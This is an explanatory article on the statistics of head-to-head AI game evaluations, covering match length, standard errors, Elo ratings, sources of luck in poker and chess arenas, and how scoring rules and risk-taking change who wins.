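# How many games are enough? Chance, risk-taking and match variance when AI players are compared head to head

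## What a short match can and cannot show

People often compare AI systems by having them play games such as chess or poker against each other. Luck affects every result, and it can largely determine who wins a short match. Suppose one player wins 60% of its games against a weaker one. In a best-of-five match, which ends when one side has three wins, the better player loses about 32% of the time. If it wins 55% of its games, it loses the match about 41% of the time.

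A game here is the smallest unit that ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and a match is a set of games between the same two players. The 60% is the better player's win probability, the share of games it would win against this opponent over an unlimited number of games. People can only estimate that probability from the score in a limited number of games.

### The best-of-five calculation

A player who wins each game with probability 0.6 can take a best-of-five match 3–0, 3–1 or 3–2. The probability of 3–0 is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Because the match ends on a win, the one loss in a 3–1 result must come in the first three games, so its probability is 3 × 0.216 × 0.4 = 0.259. In a 3–2 result, the two losses can fall among the first four games in six ways, so its probability is 6 × 0.216 × 0.4² = 0.207. In total, the better player wins the match with probability 0.683 and the weaker player with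 probability 0.317. If the better player's chance of winning each game is 0.55, the three terms are 0.166, 0.225 and 0.202, and the match probabilities are 0.593 and 0.407.

The same counting works for any length. In the notation of *Game, Set, Match* (2026), an analysis of tennis scoring, a best-of-K match has K = 2L + 1 games and goes to the first player with L + 1 wins. A player with win probability p then takes the match with probability

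$$\sum_{k=0}^{L} \binom{L+k}{k}\, p^{L+1} (1-p)^k$$

where k is the number of games the match winner loses along the way. This assumes that there are no draws, that p stays the same throughout, and that one game has no influence on the next.

Lengthening a match from best-of-five to best-of-seven only slightly cuts the stronger player's risk of losing, from 31.7% to 29.0% for a player who wins 60% of games and from 40.7% to 39.2% for one who wins 55%. *Are seven-game baseball playoffs fairer than five-game series* accounts for home advantage and finds that the longer series is at most about 3.4 percentage points fairer. Matches must be far longer to separate closely matched players reliably.

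The margin of victory gives some information about which player is better, but not much. Suppose an observer knows that one of two players has a 60% chance of beating the other in each game, but not which one. After a 3–0 result, the odds that the winner is the better player are (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. The probability is 69% after 3–1 and 60% after 3–2, the same as after a single game. Two equal players finish 3–0, one way or the other, in a quarter of their matches.

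### How a measured win rate scatters

Games between equal players are like coin tosses if there are no draws. Ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about 25% of the time, and a split of 7–3 or more lopsided about 34% of the time. Two equal chess programs would therefore produce a score at least that lopsided in about one ten-game match out of three, though a viewer who saw one beat the other 7–3 would probably call it the stronger program.

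Longer runs settle down, and the amount of scatter is easy to calculate. Score a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a single result from the average result, is √(p(1 − p)), which for equal players is 0.5, or 50 percentage points. The standard error is the typical distance of a measured average from the true one. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of games n:

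$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 100 games at a 50% win rate, the standard error is 0.5/10 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. It is 22 points for five games and 2.5 points for 400. Halving the error takes four times as many games.

About 95% of measured averages land within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so analysts usually report a range of that width around the measurement, the 95% interval. Over many repetitions of the whole exercise, a range built this way contains the true value 95% of the time. A player that wins 60 games out of 100 has a standard error of 4.9 points, and its interval runs from 50.4% to 69.6%. So a score of 60–40, which looks decisive on a scoreboard, is only just enough to exclude an even matchup, and it is compatible with anything from a trivial edge to a crushing one. (An edge is how far a player's true average result lies above even.)

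The recipe breaks down for very short matches. A 5–0 score gives a measured win rate of 100%, so the formula returns a standard error of zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if five games left no uncertainty. Comparing the score with coin flips is more useful here, since two equal players would produce a 5–0 sweep by one side or the other in one match out of sixteen on average.

### Elo differences

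Chess players express gaps in strength as differences in Elo rating, a system that the physics professor Arpad Elo devised, and most rankings of AI players have adopted the scale. If D is one player's rating minus the other's, the first player's win probability P is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}, \qquad \text{or, turned round,} \qquad D = 400 \log_{10} \frac{P}{1-P}$$

In games with draws, a draw counts as half a win and P becomes the expected score. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 1,600 on one list can't be compared with 1,600 on another unless the lists share players. The match columns below use the best-of-K formula, again without draws.

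| Win probability | Elo difference | Loses a best-of-five | Loses a best-of-seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 41% | 39% |
| 60% | 70 | 32% | 29% |
| 65% | 108 | 24% | 20% |
| 70% | 147 | 16% | 13% |
| 75% | 191 | 10% | 7% |
| 90% | 382 | 1% | 0.3% |

On this scale the 60–40 score has an interval from about 3 to about 144 points.

Extra wins change a rating more near the top of the scale. Going from 50 wins in 100 to 52 adds 14 points to the implied gap, while going from 96 to 98 adds 124. This explains the wide interval around the top rating in *TextCraft* (2026), which ranked language models on a strategy game over 100 games each, ten against each opponent. The leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, won 96 games and lost 4, and its rating of 797 has an interval from 681 to 1,053. GPT-6 Astra is clearly far ahead, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. Lower down, even the order is uncertain.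 Claude Fable 5.1 came second with 82 wins and Claude Opus 5 third with 76, and their intervals (413 to 674 and 342 to 548) overlap for most of their length.

### Why AI systems play games, and where

Games have long been used to test AI, from Deep Blue's chess to Libratus's poker. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues for using them to test language models, partly because the alternatives have flaws. Fixed sets of exam questions stop separating models once the best ones score near the maximum, and the questions can leak into training data. Votes by people or by other models avoid both problems but reflect the voters' tastes, such as a liking for long answers. In a game, the rules determine the winner, and the test gets harder as the opponents improve.

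Language models now play each other in arenas that run all year. The largest in the sources here is Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, reported 147,015 games among 39 models in ten different games. Pairs of models played more games when it was still unclear which should rank higher.

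Game Arena also stages knockout tournaments for an audience, and these are chains of short matches. Its launch in August 2025 featured a single-elimination chess exhibition among eight models. Suppose the best of eight players has a 60% chance of winning each game against any of the others, and every round is a best-of-five. It wins each round with probability 0.683, so it wins all three rounds and the title with probability 0.683³, or about 32%. *How to Choose a Champion* concludes from a mathematical analysis that knockouts produce weak champions much more often than leagues do. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the exhibition was for fun, and the official ranking came from an all-play-all schedule with over a hundred games between every pair.

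Game Arena added poker in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presented it as a test of risk management in which models must "overcome the luck of the deal". Poker comes up often below because it is the game where luck is most visible, so a few of its terms need defining.

The usual form is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Two players each have two private cards and share five community cards that are revealed in stages. Between stages, they can bet any amount up to their whole stack of chips, or fold and give up the pot. One deal, played until the pot is awarded, is called a hand, and before each hand the players post two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind. A player's win rate is the number of big blinds it wins per 100 hands, written bb/100. For example, a player that is 50 chips ahead after 100 hands with a big blind of 2 chips has a win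 rate of 25 bb/100. In Game Arena, a game is 100 hands, and each player starts every hand with 100 big blinds.

### Who won, who plays better, who reasons better

A match score shows who won. The claim that the winner is better at the game is about win probability, and the standard error indicates how strongly the score supports it. The claim that the winner reasons better is broader, because it extends a result from one game, played under one set of conditions, to a general ability. Playing more games reduces the uncertainty about which player is better at the game, but it does not show whether the result extends to reasoning in general.

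Plomecka and colleagues' detailed comparison of two models shows how wide that second gap can be. In the arena's first release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, 247 and 243, which predicts a near-even contest. In four board games (checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action), Opus 5 won 54 games, drew one and lost 13. In chess it lost all eight, and in poker it lost 118 of 200.

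The 8–0 chess result makes it hard to believe that the two players are nearly equal, because equal players would produce a sweep by either side in about 0.8% of eight-game matches. It is much weaker evidence of how large the gap is, since a player with a 70% win probability would sweep eight games 6% of the time and one with 90% would do it 43% of the time. The arena's ratings, fitted to all 8,838 of its chess games, give a better estimate of the gap, putting GPT-5.6 Sol 442 points ahead, a win probability of about 93%.

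The poker result, by contrast, comes from many games and shows a modest gap. GPT-5.6 Sol won 59% of 200 games. If the games count as independent, the standard error is 3.5 points and the 95% interval runs from 52% to 66%. Sol is probably the better poker player, but at a 59% win rate it would still lose a best-of-five match just over a third of the time.

Neither result establishes which model reasons better. Overall ratings do not settle the question either, because they average over games in which the same model can rank very differently. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, ranks first of 39 models overall and last in Dots and Boxes. In both cases, the winner also wrote more reasoning. Opus 5 wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as much per turn as its opponent in the four board games, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about twice as much as Opus 5 in poker. Some of what looks like ability may therefore be a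 difference in how much thinking each model gives a particular game.

Results also depend on the harness, the program that describes the position to the model and reads back its move. When Game Arena re-entered eight models with an updated harness, all eight ratings rose, by 21 to 101 points. The largest gain, for Claude Opus 4.6, corresponds to a win probability of roughly 64% against the same model with the old harness. Rules for illegal moves also affect results. In the chess set-up of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, a model that fails to produce a legal move in four attempts loses the game, however well it had been playing.

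There is some evidence that game results carry over. *GENSTRAT* (2026) ranked eleven language models on strategic games and then tested the ranking on new games. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.99 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). The correlation with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was lower, at 0.75. Skill at these games therefore seems to be a real and fairly stable trait that overlaps with general capability but is not the same thing. However, eleven models is a small sample, and LMArena measures what people like, which is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning.

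The near-perfect agreement seems to conflict with Game Arena, where the order of the models changes so much from game to game. The most likely explanation is that GENSTRAT's games, which it scores in chips, resemble each other more than chess resembles bargaining. Even poker may not be a single skill. *Poker Arena* (2026) scored seven models on nine aspects of play and found that four different models each led on at least one. But it used only 1,000 hands, so chance alone could have produced some of the split.

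## Measure how much chance is in the game

The more chance a game contains, the longer a match has to run before the score reflects ability. Some chance comes from the rules, such as the shuffle of a deck. The rest comes from the players and the software that connects them to the game, so even chess between two language models involves some luck.

### Where the chance comes from

Cards and dice are the obvious source of chance in a game. Because of them, good decisions sometimes lose and bad ones sometimes win, so one result reveals little about the moves behind it. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) describes this problem in training programs to play Exploding Kittens, a card game in which a player who draws the exploding card without a protective card loses at once. One of the five training methods compared the moves in a program's wins with the moves in its losses, but the same sensible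 move often appeared in both. The resulting program was the weakest of the five, winning 63% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, while the best program won 84%.

Hidden information adds chance beyond the luck of the deal. A poker player has to act against all the hands its opponent might hold, and the actual hand may be unusually strong or weak. Calling a large bet can be right on average and still lose the whole stack.

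Good poker players also randomise on purpose. Someone who bets only with strong cards is easy to read, so good players sometimes bluff with weak ones, at unpredictable moments. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) treat these choices as a separate source of luck, because a player can profit just because the opponent happened to bluff at the wrong time.

There are figures for the size of these three effects. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had 15 configurations of language models each play 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to the theoretical optimum. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, won 29 bb/100. Its luck-adjusted score, which subtracts the estimated effect of chance, was a loss of 18. The gap of 47 breaks down as follows:

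- 23.5 came from the private cards that GTO Wizard AI happened to hold.
- 9.6 came from the model's own cards and the community cards.
- 13.8 came from GTO Wizard AI's randomised actions.

Across all 15 configurations, the root mean square sizes of these effects were 16, 12 and 11 bb/100, so the program's random choices moved the results about as much as the model's own cards and the community cards did. The language models randomised much less than GTO Wizard AI, which makes them easier to exploit.

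Moving first can also decide a game. White has a small advantage in chess, and in Four in a Row the first player can force a win with perfect play. In Dark Hex, where players try to connect two sides of a board without seeing each other's stones, the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 Game Arena games, according to Plomecka and colleagues. That is an advantage of about 82 Elo points. It is probably larger between equal models, because the figure includes lopsided pairings in which the stronger model wins whether or not it moves first.

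Language models are another source of chance. They normally write by drawing each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same model can reason differently about the same position and choose a different move.

Finally, a model can lose because it runs out of time, crashes or proposes an illegal move. How often this happens depends heavily on the set-up. When Ananda Kumar had language models choose from a list of allowed moves, only 21 of 135,319 moves by Google's Gemma were illegal. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation*, which covers 57 models and 30 games, estimates a model's reliability separately from its strength in games that finish normally. This is sensible because a model that times out in 10% of its games has a different problem from one that plays badly.

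Chess has no cards, no hidden information and no need to bluff, but the first move, the models' sampling and failures are still enough to make a ranking uncertain. In an earlier Game Arena chess tournament, 18 models each played 40 games against every other model, for 680 games per model. The top two finished 6.7 Elo points apart, with a 95% interval from −62 to +67.

### The chance of being ahead

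The standard deviation of a single result combines the variation from all of these sources. Together with the better player's edge, it determines how often that player leads.

Suppose a player gains μ per unit of play on average, and single results have a standard deviation of σ. A unit can be a game, a hand or 100 hands. After n independent units, the expected total is nμ, but the standard deviation of the total is only σ√n, because good and bad luck partly cancel. For large n, the total follows a bell curve, so the chance that it is above zero is about

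$$P(\text{ahead after } n \text{ units}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre.

The formula also works for ordinary games. If a player wins 60% of its games, and a win counts as +0.5 and a loss as −0.5, the edge is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The formula gives the player an 85% chance of being ahead after 25 games, which matches the exact calculation.

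Poker is much noisier. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's win rate at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), and *DeepStack* (2017) gives the same figure as a rule-of-thumb target for professionals. If the standard deviation is 100 bb/100, the professional is ahead after 100 hands with probability Φ(0.05), or 52%. The probability rises to 56% after 1,000 hands, so the weaker player would still be ahead almost half the time. It reaches 69% after 10,000 hands and 94% after 100,000.

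### How large the standard deviation is in poker

The assumed 100 is probably a little low for heads-up no-limit play. Three rough estimates, worked out here from published results, come out higher.

- In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by just over 9 bb/100. Burch and colleagues describe the result as only on the edge of statistical significance. If the 95% interval just reached zero and the hands were independent, the standard deviation was about 9 × √800 / 1.96, or 130.
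- In Provost and colleagues' test, the median standard error of the luck-adjusted scores was 5.1 bb/100 over 5,000 hands. Scaling up to 100-hand units gives 5.1 × √50 = 36. The adjustment cuts the standard deviation about threefold, so the unadjusted figure is about 110.
- The raw and adjusted scores in the same test typically differed by 25 bb/100, which implies 25 × √50, or about 175. This figure rests on only 15 configurations, some of which played wildly, and could easily be 20% off.

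A value of 130 is a reasonable starting point. Provost and colleagues gave each player 200 big blinds. Game Arena's players start each hand with 100, which limits the largest losses and probably lowers the value.

| Hands played | Ahead if σ = 100 | Ahead if σ = 130 | Ahead if σ = 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 52% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 55% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 65% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 94% | 89% | 82% |

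At 130, the professional still trails after 100,000 hands about one time in nine. Past human–machine matches are consistent with this. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the organisers of the match after Claudico's raised the number of hands by half, to 120,000, and this time the result was conclusive.

The rules also affect how much chance is in the game. In limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, the standard deviation is typically about 60 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), according to Billings and Kan in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*. Even there, luck can look like skill for a long time. Billings and Kan matched a program that always calls against one that always raises, so neither had any edge. After 100,000 hands, one was ahead by 2.6 bb/100, and its lead had grown steadily enough to suggest that it was outplaying the other. The standard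 error was 2.2 bb/100, so the result was unremarkable. In a second match, one program won about 25 bb/100 over a stretch of 10,000 hands. That stretch was picked out afterwards because it was extreme, but it is longer than most competitive matches.

### Running a pilot

For a new game or a new pair of models, the best way to estimate the standard deviation is to run a small pilot before the real match. If the results follow a bell curve, 50 games are enough to estimate it to within about 10%, and 200 games to within about 5%. Poker takes more games, because a few huge pots account for much of the variation.

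A simple pilot has a model play a copy of itself. Neither copy has a true edge, so any difference between their scores is due to chance or the seat. However, the spread of scores depends on playing style. When Billings and Kan had a well-designed limit program play itself, the standard deviation was 47 big blinds per 100 hands, compared with 69 when the calling program played the raising program. It is therefore worth adding some games between the two models being compared.

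In games that end only in a win, a draw or a loss, self-play is useful mainly for measuring the draw rate and the seat advantage. If a share d of games ends in a draw, the standard deviation of a game's score between equal players falls from 0.5 to √((1 − d)/4). Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol drew 26 of their 40 games in Game Arena's Coin Game, in which teams collect coins. At that draw rate, the standard deviation is 0.30.

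Repeating seeds separates the remaining sources. A seed is the number that fixes a game's random events, so the same cards can come up again. Suppose a model plays its own copy on S different seeds, R times each, and the experimenter records every result from the first seat's point of view. The average result is then the seat advantage. Differences between repeats of one seed come from the models' sampling, and the averages for different seeds vary according to

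$$\text{variance of seed averages} = \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{sampling}}^2}{R}$$

Suppose 100 seeds are each played four times, in poker games of 100 hands. Results for the same seed have a standard deviation of 100, and the seed averages have a standard deviation of 71. Sampling alone would give the averages a standard deviation of 100/√4 = 50, so the cards contribute a standard deviation of √(71² − 50²), or about 50. The total standard deviation is √(100² + 50²), or about 112, and the cards account for about a fifth of the variance.

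Real data suggest a similar split. Plomecka and colleagues found that pairing games with the same cards and swapped seats, which cancels the effect of the seed, narrows the poker intervals by 10%. This lowers the variance by 19%, so the cards probably explain only about a fifth of the variation in who wins a 100-hand game. Most of the rest comes from models acting differently when dealt the same cards again.

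Repeats of one seed are not independent games. In the example, the standard error of the seat advantage is 71/√100, or 7.1, while treating all 400 games as independent would give 5.6. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the software around a model in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*. Each scenario fixed the seed and one player's seat for four matches of a strategy board game, and they correctly computed the uncertainty from whole scenarios instead of single matches.

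The seat can matter even when it adds little to the variance. In Dark Hex, the first mover wins 61.6% of games between equal players, so the seat explains only about 5% of the variance of a single game. But a model that always moved first would gain the full 82 Elo points, and playing more games would not remove that advantage.

### Measures of skill and chance

Researchers have also tried to place whole games on a scale from chance to skill, partly because many countries regulate gambling according to which one predominates. *Measuring skill and chance in games* (Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, 2020) uses the standard deviation of players' ratings. Every player starts at zero, and after each game the rating changes by k × (actual score − expected score), where k is a constant chosen for each game to fit the data best. The ratings spread out in a game of skill but stay close together in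 a game of pure chance, because past results don't help predict future ones.

The benchmark for deciding when skill predominates is "50%-chess", a database of chess results in which coin flips replace half of the outcomes, with draws as common as in the original. Player ratings are less spread out in poker and backgammon than in this hybrid, so by this measure both games depend mostly on chance. Poker involves about as much skill as chess with 75% of the results replaced by coin flips.

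That does not make poker a lottery. After about 100 games, a poker player who is one standard deviation better than the opponent has a 75% chance of having won more games, according to *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021). By the formula for being ahead, that player wins about 53.4% of single games, a gap of roughly 23 Elo points. (Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* garbles this as "75 per cent more likely", which is a much weaker claim than a 75% chance.)

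Other studies express the same idea in hands. Duersch and colleagues cite one in which skill overtakes chance at about 750 hands of online poker. Another found that a player from the top 1% needs about 1,500 hands to have a 75% chance of outperforming one from the bottom 1%. The professional with an edge of 5 bb/100 needs about 31,000 hands to reach 75%, if the standard deviation is 130. The numbers differ mainly because the gaps in ability differ, so no single number of hands marks the point where poker becomes a game of skill.

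The same problem affects every measure of this type. *Ludometrics* (2018) makes it explicit by defining the "returns to skill" as the degree to which players' chances against a random opponent vary across a population. Luck is whatever that variation leaves unexplained, whether it comes from dice or from erratic play. On this definition, the same game can be mostly luck among experts and mostly skill in a mixed group. Exploding Kittens depends heavily on luck, yet Ananda Kumar's trained programs won 8.5 games for every one won by the language model Qwen3-30B, a gap of about 370 points.

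### Rating spreads in Game Arena

Game Arena's ratings for each game allow a similar comparison for language models. The spread below is the gap in Elo points between the first-ranked and last-ranked models in November 2026.

| Game | Hidden information | Advantage of moving first | Models | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | No | Small | 39 | 1,648 |
| Checkers | No | None | 39 | 1,375 |
| Lines of Action | No | Slight | 39 | 1,274 |
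| Four in a Row | No | Decisive with perfect play | 39 | 995 |
| Dots and Boxes | No | Depends on the board | 39 | 907 |
| Word Association (team word clues) | Yes | Teams alternate starts | 37 | 706 |
| Dark Hex | Yes | First mover won 61.6% | 39 | 544 |
| Coin Game | Yes | None | 39 | 514 |
| Poker | Yes | Cancels out | 28 | 439 |
| Bargaining | Yes | Small | 39 | 317 |

Every game in which the players see everything has a wider spread than every game with hidden information. Luck is probably part of the reason, but not all of it. Draws pull expected scores towards 50% and are common in Bargaining and the Coin Game. Chess may also spread the models out because some play it very badly.

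The chess and poker figures need two corrections before they can be compared. First, the tables contain different models. Gemini 4 Carbon, which leads the chess table by 188 points, does not appear in the poker table. Among the 28 models in both, the gap between first and last is 1,459 points in chess and 439 in poker. Second, this gap depends heavily on outliers, and Gemini 3.5 Flash is 187 points below the next model in poker. The standard deviation of the ratings, which is less sensitive to outliers, is 414 points in chess and 85 in poker, or 60 in poker without Gemini 3.5 Flash.

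Second, the spread depends on how many hands make up one poker game. A player that wins 60% of 100-hand games has a rating lead of 70 points. With the same edge per hand, by the formula, it would win 55% of 25-hand games (35 points), 69% of 400-hand games (142 points) and 99.4% of 10,000-hand games (about 900 points). The players and the rules are the same in all four cases, but more luck averages out within a longer game. Lambrecht, who co-wrote the skill study, found a similar pattern among human players, whose online poker ratings spread less in faster formats.

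Lengthening poker games to about 2,000 hands would raise the standard deviation of the ratings from 85 points to about 414, as wide as in chess. But Game Arena's format doesn't make poker look unfairly random, because a 100-hand poker game already takes about 258 model calls per player, against 42 for a chess game, and costs about $35 to run, against $8. Cutting poker to the same number of calls as chess would leave about 16 hands per game and reduce the standard deviation to about 34 points. Chess separates these models far more efficiently than poker does, both per call and per dollar.

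## Choose the score and account for risk-taking

How much risk a player should take depends on how the match is scored. If a poker match counts total chips, the best play is whatever gains the most chips on average. If only finishing ahead counts, a player should gamble when behind and play safe when in front. A different scoring rule can therefore reverse the ranking of two AI players, even if both play exactly as before. A weaker player can also win more often just by gambling, which means choosing actions that widen the spread of results, whether or not they change the average.

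### What each score rewards

Most comparisons use one of four scores.

| Score | What it rewards | Best attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Total chips | Large margins, including against weak opponents | Ignore it and take the highest average |
| Games won | Being ahead when each game ends, by any margin | Gamble when behind, protect a lead |
| Matches won | Beating many opponents, however narrowly | The same, over the whole match |
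| Survival | Outlasting the other players | Usually caution, but more risk if only first place counts |

The first two can call for very different play. Suppose two poker players play a 100-hand game and start every hand with 100 big blinds. A player who always folds loses 1.5 big blinds every two hands, because it posts the small blind (half a big blind) in one and the big blind in the other. If it wins the opponent's whole stack in the first hand, it can fold the other 99, lose at most 74.5 big blinds and still win the game. With ten hands left, a lead of 8 big blinds is enough to win by folding. When total chips count, folding every hand would be a serious mistake, because it loses 75 big blinds per 100 hands.

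The 2006 computer poker competition ran one tournament under each kind of score. Littman and Zinkevich, in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, describe both, which used limit hold'em. The bankroll tournament ranked four programs by total winnings, with 40,000 hands between each pair. The series tournament ranked four programs by the number of opponents they beat, with 12,000 hands between each pair. These are the bankroll results, converted to bb/100:

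| Program | Against Hyperborean | Against BluffBot | Against Monash BPP | Against Teddy | Average | Opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | – | +5 | +72 | +41 | +39 | 3 |
| BluffBot | −5 | – | +53 | −19 | +10 | 1 |
| Monash BPP | −72 | −53 | – | +117 | −3 | 1 |
| Teddy | −41 | +19 | −117 | – | −46 | 1 |

BluffBot finished second on money even though it lost to Teddy, which finished last. If the organisers had counted opponents beaten, BluffBot, Monash BPP and Teddy would have tied with one each. Teddy's win over BluffBot was more than six standard errors from zero, so luck doesn't explain it. Monash BPP finished third almost entirely because of its match with Teddy, in which Teddy lost more than the 75 bb/100 it would have lost by always folding. Against the other two programs, Monash BPP lost 62 bb/100 on average.

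In the series tournament, where a program called GS2 played instead of Teddy, the programs ranked in the same order under both scores: Hyperborean, BluffBot, GS2, Monash BPP. The choice of score mattered much more when the field included a player that one opponent could exploit heavily.

Rankings by games won and by matches won can differ in the same way. Ananda Kumar gives an example with four opponents. One agent wins 70% of its games in two matches and 45% in the other two, so it wins 57.5% of its games overall but has a 2–2 match record. Another wins 52% of its games in three matches and 48% in the fourth, so it wins only 51% overall but has a 3–1 record.

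The same thing happened in his Exploding Kittens tournament, in which each of 50 agents played 500 games against every other. One agent won 58.5% of its games, the highest share, but lost 11 of its 49 matches and came eighth by opponents beaten. It won 76% of games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest. When he switched between the two scores, 23 of the 50 agents moved two or more places.

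Both scores are valid, but the match record is noisier among close rivals. A 52% result over 500 games is less than one standard error from even, yet it counts as a full win. Counting games won instead of averaging margins also discards information. If margins follow a bell curve and the edge is small, counting wins takes about 1.6 times as many games to detect the same edge. (For a mean margin μ with standard deviation σ, the win rate is about 0.4μ/σ above a half, and its standard error over n games is 0.5/√n. It is therefore only 0.8 times as many standard errors from even as the average margin, and 1/0.8² is about 1.6.) In poker, a few huge pots make the average margin noisier, so averaging margins has a smaller advantage and can even be worse than counting wins.

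In *Poker Arena*, seven models played 50 games of 20 hands at one table. GPT-5.4 finished first in nine games and Grok 4 in eight, but GPT-5.4 lost 1,060 chips overall while Grok 4 gained 3,705. Chance alone could easily have made first places and chips rank the two models differently. The chip gap is 95 per game, and its standard error is about 96, assuming the two models' results are independent. These results are therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.4 gambled for first places.

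### How gambling can beat skill

A player whose final lead has an expected value of 5 points and a standard deviation of 10 wins with probability Φ(5/10), or 69%, by the formula for being ahead. If its opponent starts making large bets that are fair on average, the standard deviation might rise to 25. The expected lead is still 5 points, but the better player then wins with probability Φ(5/25), or 58%. The opponent's chance rises from 31% to 42%, although it has not become any better at judging positions.

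The weaker player can benefit even from bets that lose points on average. With a standard deviation of 25, the better player would need an expected lead of 12.5 points to get back to a 69% chance of winning. The weaker player can therefore give up as much as 7.5 extra points on average before the gambling stops helping.

If the results follow a bell curve, taking more risk can bring the weaker player's chance of winning close to 50% but never above it. If the results are lopsided, its chance can exceed 50%. For example, a player that wins 10 chips in 60% of games and loses 20 in the other 40% loses 2 chips per game on average but wins most of the games.

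Dubins and Savage's result on "bold play" is the classic version of the argument. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Primitive Casinos* describes a gambler who needs to reach a fixed target and can stake any amount at a casino whose odds are fair or worse. The gambler's best strategy is to stake everything, or just enough to hit the target if that is less. Suppose someone has $50, needs $100 and wins each even-money bet 45% of the time. A single $50 bet therefore succeeds 45% of the time. Betting $10 at a time, until the money reaches $100 or runs out, succeeds 27% of the time. With $1 bets, the chance is about 1 in 23,000, because the casino's small edge applies to many more bets.

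In a match, the stronger player has an edge like a casino's, so the weaker player should prefer a few large pots to many small ones. But unlike a casino, a poker player can decline a large bet by folding. If the weaker player keeps betting its whole stack, the stronger one can wait for a good hand before calling, so these gambles are rarely fair. The case for bold play also assumes a fixed target, and bold play is not always best if the gambler's debt grows with every bet.

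Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, gives a rule for deciding how much a gamble is worth in sport. A team should choose the strategy with the highest value of

$$Z = \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{opp}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma_{\text{opp}}^2}}$$

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of its final score, and the subscript marks the opponent's. When many plays remain, the chance of winning is about Φ(Z). For a team that expects to lose, Z is negative, so a wider spread brings it closer to zero. For a team that expects to win, a wider spread lowers Z.

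His basketball example shows that being the underdog is not enough to justify gambling. A team makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its threes, while its opponent makes 55% of its twos. Shooting only threes cuts the team's average score by 10% and raises its variance by about 90%. Under the rule, the team should shoot twos when the score is level, because the lower average from threes outweighs the benefit of their extra variance. It should switch to threes once it trails by more than about 0.39 points per remaining possession, or about eight points with 20 possessions left.

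Over a very large number of plays, the average gap in score grows faster than the spread, so Skinner concludes that the best strategy is the one with the highest average. A longer match therefore reduces the benefit of taking risks as well as the effect of luck.

Economists have studied the same incentive among workers who compete for a promotion. In the model in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002), contestants choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. In the only equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, they take too much risk and make little effort. Extra effort matters less when results vary widely, so both sides can work less. Giving the top prize to the most moderate result instead of the highest can restore effort and low risk.

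Hvide and Kristiansen (2000), in *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, study how often a selection contest picks a strong contestant. In their model, a strong contestant who plays safe always beats a weak one who plays safe. But if the weak one gambles and gets the top result 30% of the time, it beats a safe-playing strong one 30% of the time. They show that adding a third contestant, or improving the average quality of the field, can make a strong winner less likely because contestants may gamble more in response. In a simpler version they mention, where results follow a bell curve and contestants can widen the spread without penalty, the weak contestants gamble without limit and each of n contestants wins with probability 1/n, whatever its ability.

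### When a strong player is too cautious

A favourite usually gains from reducing the spread, but only if the spread falls by a larger percentage than the expected lead does. A player with an expected lead of 5 and a standard deviation of 10 wins 69% of the time. If it plays more safely and gets a lead of 3 and a standard deviation of 5, it wins 73%. If the standard deviation only falls to 8, it wins 65%.

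*Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) makes the same point in general terms, and Skinner gives an example. A team that makes 55% of its two-point shots leads an opponent that makes 50% of its two-point shots and 55% of its free throws. If the leader fouls on purpose, the opponent takes two free throws instead of one two-point shot, which raises its average from 1.0 to 1.1 points per possession. That equals the leader's own average, so the leader loses its scoring advantage for the rest of the game. With a moderate lead and little time left, fouling still improves the leader's chance of winning, because free throws have about half the variance and make a comeback less likely.

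The opposite problem arises when only first place counts in a large field. Even a strong player is then likely to be beaten by at least one opponent unless it scores very high, and playing safe makes very high scores rare. Suppose eleven players each get an independent score that follows a bell curve, and the highest score wins. Ten of the players are identical, and the eleventh has an average half a standard deviation above theirs. If its scores spread as widely as theirs, it wins 18.5% of games. If its spread is half as wide, it wins 8.4%, which is less than the 9.1% it would win if all eleven players were identical.

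In this example the better player has the highest average score of the eleven, so it would come first in a ranking by average score.

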